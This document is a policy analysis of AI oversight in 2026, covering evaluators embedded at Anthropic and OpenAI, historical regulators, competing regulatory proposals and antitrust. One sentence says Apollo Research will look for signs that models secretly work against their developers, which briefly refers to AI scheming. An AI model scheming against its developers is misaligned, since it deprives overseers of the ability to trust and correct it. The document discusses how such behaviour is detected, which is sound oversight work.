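The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would plainly fail to meet.

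On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, with desks, company equipment and access to most of the internal tools that its own risk researchers use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they cannot see customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, in general, the design of the models. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove information only in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Only METR has this level of access so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need its permission to publish.

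OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

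In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. That seems right based on the published terms, because OpenAI gives each group the access it needs for a particular assessment, while an employee could follow an unexpected discovery into other areas.

Evaluators also need AI companies' staff to be willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the former employees says colleagues are now afraid to speak.

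Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and a regulator can act on what they find. METR's staff at Anthropic can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.

Concentration makes this kind of oversight more feasible. If Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each admitted six people, 30 specialists could cover the five main American developers. However, few organisations can supply such people, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a type of flaw, both companies' models could pass with it. No evaluator appears to have similar access at Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business, or at Hugging Face.

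## Whether oversight should be built before or after consolidation

European lawmakers had to postpone the rules they wrote early for high-risk AI, and American officials, who had waited, had to improvise. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its worst effects. By the time those effects are obvious, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

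Collingridge recommended decisions that governments could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake. For example, a testing rule might cost companies $100 million a year and have a 40% chance of targeting the wrong danger. If officials need ten years to fix a bad rule, the expected waste is $400 million. Halving the chance of error would reduce that waste by $200 million, while fixing a bad rule after one year would reduce it by $360 million.

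George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised a different worry in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each protected company but costs each customer so little that few customers fight it. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway freight travelled long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. The pattern fits his theory, though it can't show who persuaded whom. A few years after the paper was published, Congress deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of most of the protected companies, which his theory does not easily explain.

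By Stigler's reasoning, consolidation makes regulatory capture more likely. A favourable rule worth $1 billion a year to an industry is worth $2 million a year to each of 500 equal companies but $200 million to each of five. This is a reason to set up a regulator while an industry still has many companies, although starting early also gives the industry more time to win the regulator over.

### The case for acting first

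Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

If a small cloud company borrowed $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and the price of computing then halved, the chips might be worth $5 billion. The company's lenders would then have to sell the chips to someone with cash, perhaps a hyperscaler. The US merger guidelines let a company defend an otherwise illegal purchase by showing that the firm it is buying would otherwise fail and that no other suitable buyer exists. Merger review could therefore be most lenient during a crash.

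A crash may already have started. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, and a fund of chip companies stood 42% below its summer peak, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). But share prices can fall without companies failing. Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads* points out that AI revenue has grown even faster than spending on data centres, thanks to coding tools, but that hyperscalers, which used to pay for data centres mostly in cash, now borrow heavily. In a severe crash, some of them might have to sell data centres instead of buying their rivals'.

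Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that authorities should make cloud companies unwind their stakes in AI developers before a crash. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon could suffer a large loss on its shares and also lose revenue from a major customer. Unwinding the stakes now would limit the damage, but forcing several companies to sell at once could itself push prices down.

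Ramzanali and Lenhart worry that Congress will build up "regulatory debt" if it keeps responding to each problem separately. This debt accumulates when governments stretch old laws to cover new technologies. The term adapts an idea from software engineering, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline make every later change more expensive.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's main example is privacy. In 1973 a US government advisory committee recommended principles for handling personal data, including a right for people to see and correct their records. Congress applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws for particular industries or in response to scandals, including one on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. That left the FTC to police internet companies under its general consumer protection powers. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress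 to create one expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

The privacy example is good evidence that a stopgap can last for decades. But lawmakers can also learn from stopgaps, and Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that any one of the current approaches may be better than nothing. For instance, a new agency could use California's incident reports to learn which failures are common before it writes its first rule.

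Ramzanali has also suggested a compromise on timing. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he urges lawmakers to prepare reforms now so that they have good ones ready if a crash makes it politically possible to pass them. This would avoid drafting in a panic, but the dominant companies Wheeler describes might buy their rivals before Congress passed the reforms.

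The case for acting early is clearest in markets that are still competitive. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Von Thun makes this case for personal AI agents, which can shop, send emails and book restaurants for their users. An agent with access to someone's bank account, calendar and messages is much harder to leave than a chatbot, and Google and Microsoft already bundle agents with their older products. Von Thun runs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and his forecast of an oligopoly may be wrong. But one of his remedies, requiring companies to make their services work together so that users can switch easily, would benefit customers even if the market stayed competitive.

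### The case for waiting or using other tools

Opponents of early rules often point to fixed costs. If every developer needed an independent audit costing $2 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on the audit. Anthropic, at its early-2026 revenue rate of $30 billion a year, would spend less than 0.01%.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would exempt every model below the frontier from his proposed testing scheme. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this as a way to avoid the charge that large companies use regulation to hold back small ones. The exemption works well for a university laboratory, but a start-up about to catch up with Google would still have to pay for testing and would initially face tests that the established companies had helped design.

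Waiting for fewer companies to supervise makes little sense, because a merger or two would save a regulator only a few inspections. Akimitsu makes a better argument, for using tools other than antitrust law, which he says can't reach the most concentrated layers, such as lithography and gallium refining, because they are under foreign or state control. Governments contest those layers with export controls and subsidies instead. These tools can work even after an industry has consolidated, because much of the concentration results from where companies built factories. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium ore and has no deposits of its own. China's near-monopoly comes from refining, which other countries could rebuild.

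"Cannot reach" is too strong, though. American officials sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company, and China attached conditions when an American company bought an Israeli one. Competition authorities can often act against foreign companies that do business in their territory, but they can't create a competitor to ASML. That seriously limits competition policy, but it gives safety officials no reason to wait, because they can test a model trained in California no matter how many companies make lithography machines in the Netherlands.

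### Railways: a commission that came late

The historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026) that American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At the peak, in the early 1870s, companies spent nearly 5% of GDP a year on construction. A historian of the period explains in an essay on the website Bunk that railways could charge different customers different rates where they had no real competitors. A farmer with only one line nearby had to pay whatever the company charged.

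Several states capped railway rates in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate journeys, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the following year. By then, the country had about 150,000 miles of railway, roughly 60% of its 1916 total.

The Interstate Commerce Commission was weak as well as late. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given it the power to set rates, and it did not get that power until 1906. The railways were also formidable lobbyists, and a speaker in an interview published by Derek Thompson credits them with creating modern political lobbying.

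Historians disagree about whether the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway executives wanted federal regulation to protect them from price wars and hostile states. Others have replied that merchants and farmers pushed at least as hard for the law. The industry's hopes for the commission once it existed are better documented. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US Attorney General the next year, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it, because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

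Wheeler's warning fits what happened after the crash of 1893. Companies that owned about a quarter of the network went bankrupt, and the banker J.P. Morgan reorganised many of them. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. If the groups had been equal in size, they would have added only about 635 points to a national Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, even though a farmer with access to only one line faced a monopoly.

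The United States already had a railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, when the crash of 1893 came. The commission could not stop the consolidation that followed because it had no authority over mergers until 1920. Creating an agency before a crash does little good unless the agency can review the purchases that follow.

Governments have sometimes been able to reverse a merger after it happened. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld an order against Northern Securities, a holding company that controlled two competing railways in the north-west. Shareholders could take back their railway shares, and the tracks were still there. A court would have much less to return after a deal like Nvidia's with Groq.

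Late regulation worked much better for safety. Workers used to stand between railway cars to join them by hand, which killed hundreds and injured thousands each year. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but railway companies exchanged cars, so each gained little from adopting it unless the others did too. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and better brakes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission enforced the rule. Injuries from coupling cars fell steeply. By waiting, Congress could choose a remedy that engineers had already tested, but workers had suffered avoidable injuries for 20 years. Each accident harmed few people, so Congress could learn from repeated failures, but officials might not get a second chance if an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic.

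### Nuclear power: a commission that came first

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, 11 years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. At first, only the government could own reactors and their fuel. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them, and directed the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it.

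The conflict became visible in 1956, when electricity companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers said there was not enough information to be confident that it would be safe at that site. The AEC kept their report from the public and allowed construction. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured. In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, historians who worked for the AEC's successor, portray the officials in the Fermi dispute as taking safety seriously but believing that the country needed reactors quickly.

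Insurance was another problem. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress limited the total compensation for one accident to $560 million, or 8% of the estimate. The limit encouraged companies to build reactors because it transferred much of the risk to people who lived near them.

Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that federal experts had to create demand for nuclear power because few electricity companies were asking for it. AI companies, by contrast, are investing hundreds of billions of dollars without an agency's urging. An AI regulator would therefore have less need to promote its industry, but its political leaders might still want it to. Trump assigned his Super Intelligence Force, which also oversees the White House safety accord, to ensure that America keeps leading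 the world in super intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. This separated the two jobs more than 20 years after the 1954 law, but separation alone was not enough: after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found serious failings in the NRC too.

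The AEC's early start did not prevent concentration either. By the 1970s four companies supplied nearly all American power reactors, with General Electric and Westinghouse in the lead. But it did establish a licence that the government could later use to protect competition. From 1970 the AEC had to ask the Attorney General whether a proposed plant would harm competition, and it could attach conditions to the licence. Regulators used this power to make large electricity companies share transmission lines or nuclear power with small ones. An agency that licensed frontier models or large data centres could have a similar duty, which would connect safety oversight to ownership while leaving the competition analysis to antitrust lawyers.

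The early start was therefore valuable, but Congress could have avoided a lot of trouble by separating promotion from regulation in 1954. In this case, the agency's job mattered at least as much as when it opened.

### Who would pay the examiner, and when

Four kinds of proposal were under discussion in late 2026.

| Proposal | When it could bind companies | Who would pay the examiner | Who could stop a model |
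|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | After a voluntary period of unstated length | Mostly AI companies, through a shared body | The body, by failing a model |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Once Congress passed it | The developer under examination | A federal judge |
| A new federal agency | After Congress created it and it hired staff | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | The agency, if Congress let it |
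| Conditions on a merger | When the deal closed | Usually the merging company | Nobody, in most cases |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

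The idea gained support. Within days, the administration was considering something similar, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the plan, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

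Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed, under an agency that can overrule it. AI has no comparable laws or agency. Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, and its staff are experts on financial markets. A voluntary scheme could start without a new law, but making it compulsory would probably require one. The wait could be long, because nobody has said how reliable the tests must be before the scheme becomes compulsory.

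FINRA's history shows why the supervisor matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, and in 1996 the SEC punished it for failing to do so. The settlement required it to give the public more seats than the industry on its board.

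FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) on Bureaucracy Times, a little-known blog. The report needs confirmation. If it is right, the public majority may disappear 30 years after the scandal that produced it. Christie and Schultz could find the problem because share prices were public, but an outside economist would have no comparable record of tests that an AI standards body ran in private.

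Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the FINRA model can work if its designers limit what AI companies' money pays for. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Under their plan, AI companies would not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. They would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Developers would also have to promise several years of money and access in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally.

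That last idea would help with a problem the OpenAI investigation exposed, which is that METR depended on the company's invitation. But Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who would supply the neutral money. They argue that the unanswered questions are no reason to delay, and that the body should present its early results as provisional. This is close to what Collingridge recommended.

Anthropic's draft bill offers less independence than Dario Amodei proposed in July, when he wanted a federal agency that could, from the agency's first day, block a model's release, like the aviation regulator, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The draft that leaked in October would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a release. To qualify, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more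 than 50 people, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Suppose officials believed a model had a 10% chance of causing a $20 billion cyberattack within a year. The expected damage would be $2 billion, but a judge might well decide that a 10% chance over a year was not an imminent danger.

Developers could not tie their evaluators' fees to the results, but a fixed fee does not remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one away. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

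Bullock also gives the best defence of the draft, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks people who care about safety might reasonably limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. The June order against Anthropic's own models makes this a serious concern. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible safeguard, and judges can issue temporary orders within a day if necessary. But the high threshold and the self-certified evaluators do nothing to prevent political abuse.

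*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act to defend overriding state laws, but argued that Congress should do so only in exchange for a very strong national standard.

The nuclear precedent is less helpful to Anthropic than Cimino suggests. When Minnesota tried to set much stricter limits than the AEC on a power station's radioactive discharges, federal courts ruled that it could not. The AEC itself then proposed far tighter targets in 1971, so the state had probably been right to worry. Nuclear companies also needed a federal licence to build or run a reactor. Anthropic's draft would take power from the states without requiring developers to get a licence.

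A new federal agency would keep developers from choosing their examiners, even if the industry funded it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees that Congress requires nuclear companies to pay, and a company can't stop paying because it dislikes an inspection. A similar fee could easily pay for AI testing. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together paid $100 million a year, that would be about 0.014% of their combined planned investment for 2026.

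The main objection to Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency is the time it would take to set up. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a consumer protection agency in July 2010, and it opened a year later. If Congress passed an AI law in the summer of 2027, which would be fast, an agency that took as long to set up would open in the summer of 2028. The agency would also have to balance several goals. If the only serious challenger to OpenAI released a dangerous model, officials responsible for competition might hesitate to withdraw it. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests giving the final decision on safety to officials who are not also responsible for competition.

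Merger conditions could take effect sooner, because a company that wants to close a deal has a reason to agree to them. Some regulators can impose broad conditions. In 2016 Wheeler's FCC let the cable company Charter buy Time Warner Cable only if it promised not to impose data caps on its broadband customers for seven years. The FCC could do this because the law required it to consider the public interest. Sharma wants officials reviewing a merger of two American electricity companies to consider separating their regulated business from their bets on AI data centres, so that households don't pay if the expected demand never comes.

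The Justice Department, which is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, has to show that a merger may harm competition, and its conditions have to address that harm. It could demand equal treatment for AMD's chips and appoint a monitor at Nvidia's expense, but it would struggle to justify an order to test popular models for dangerous abilities. Merger conditions also expire, and they bind only companies that make deals, so Google could launch its own model hub without needing permission.
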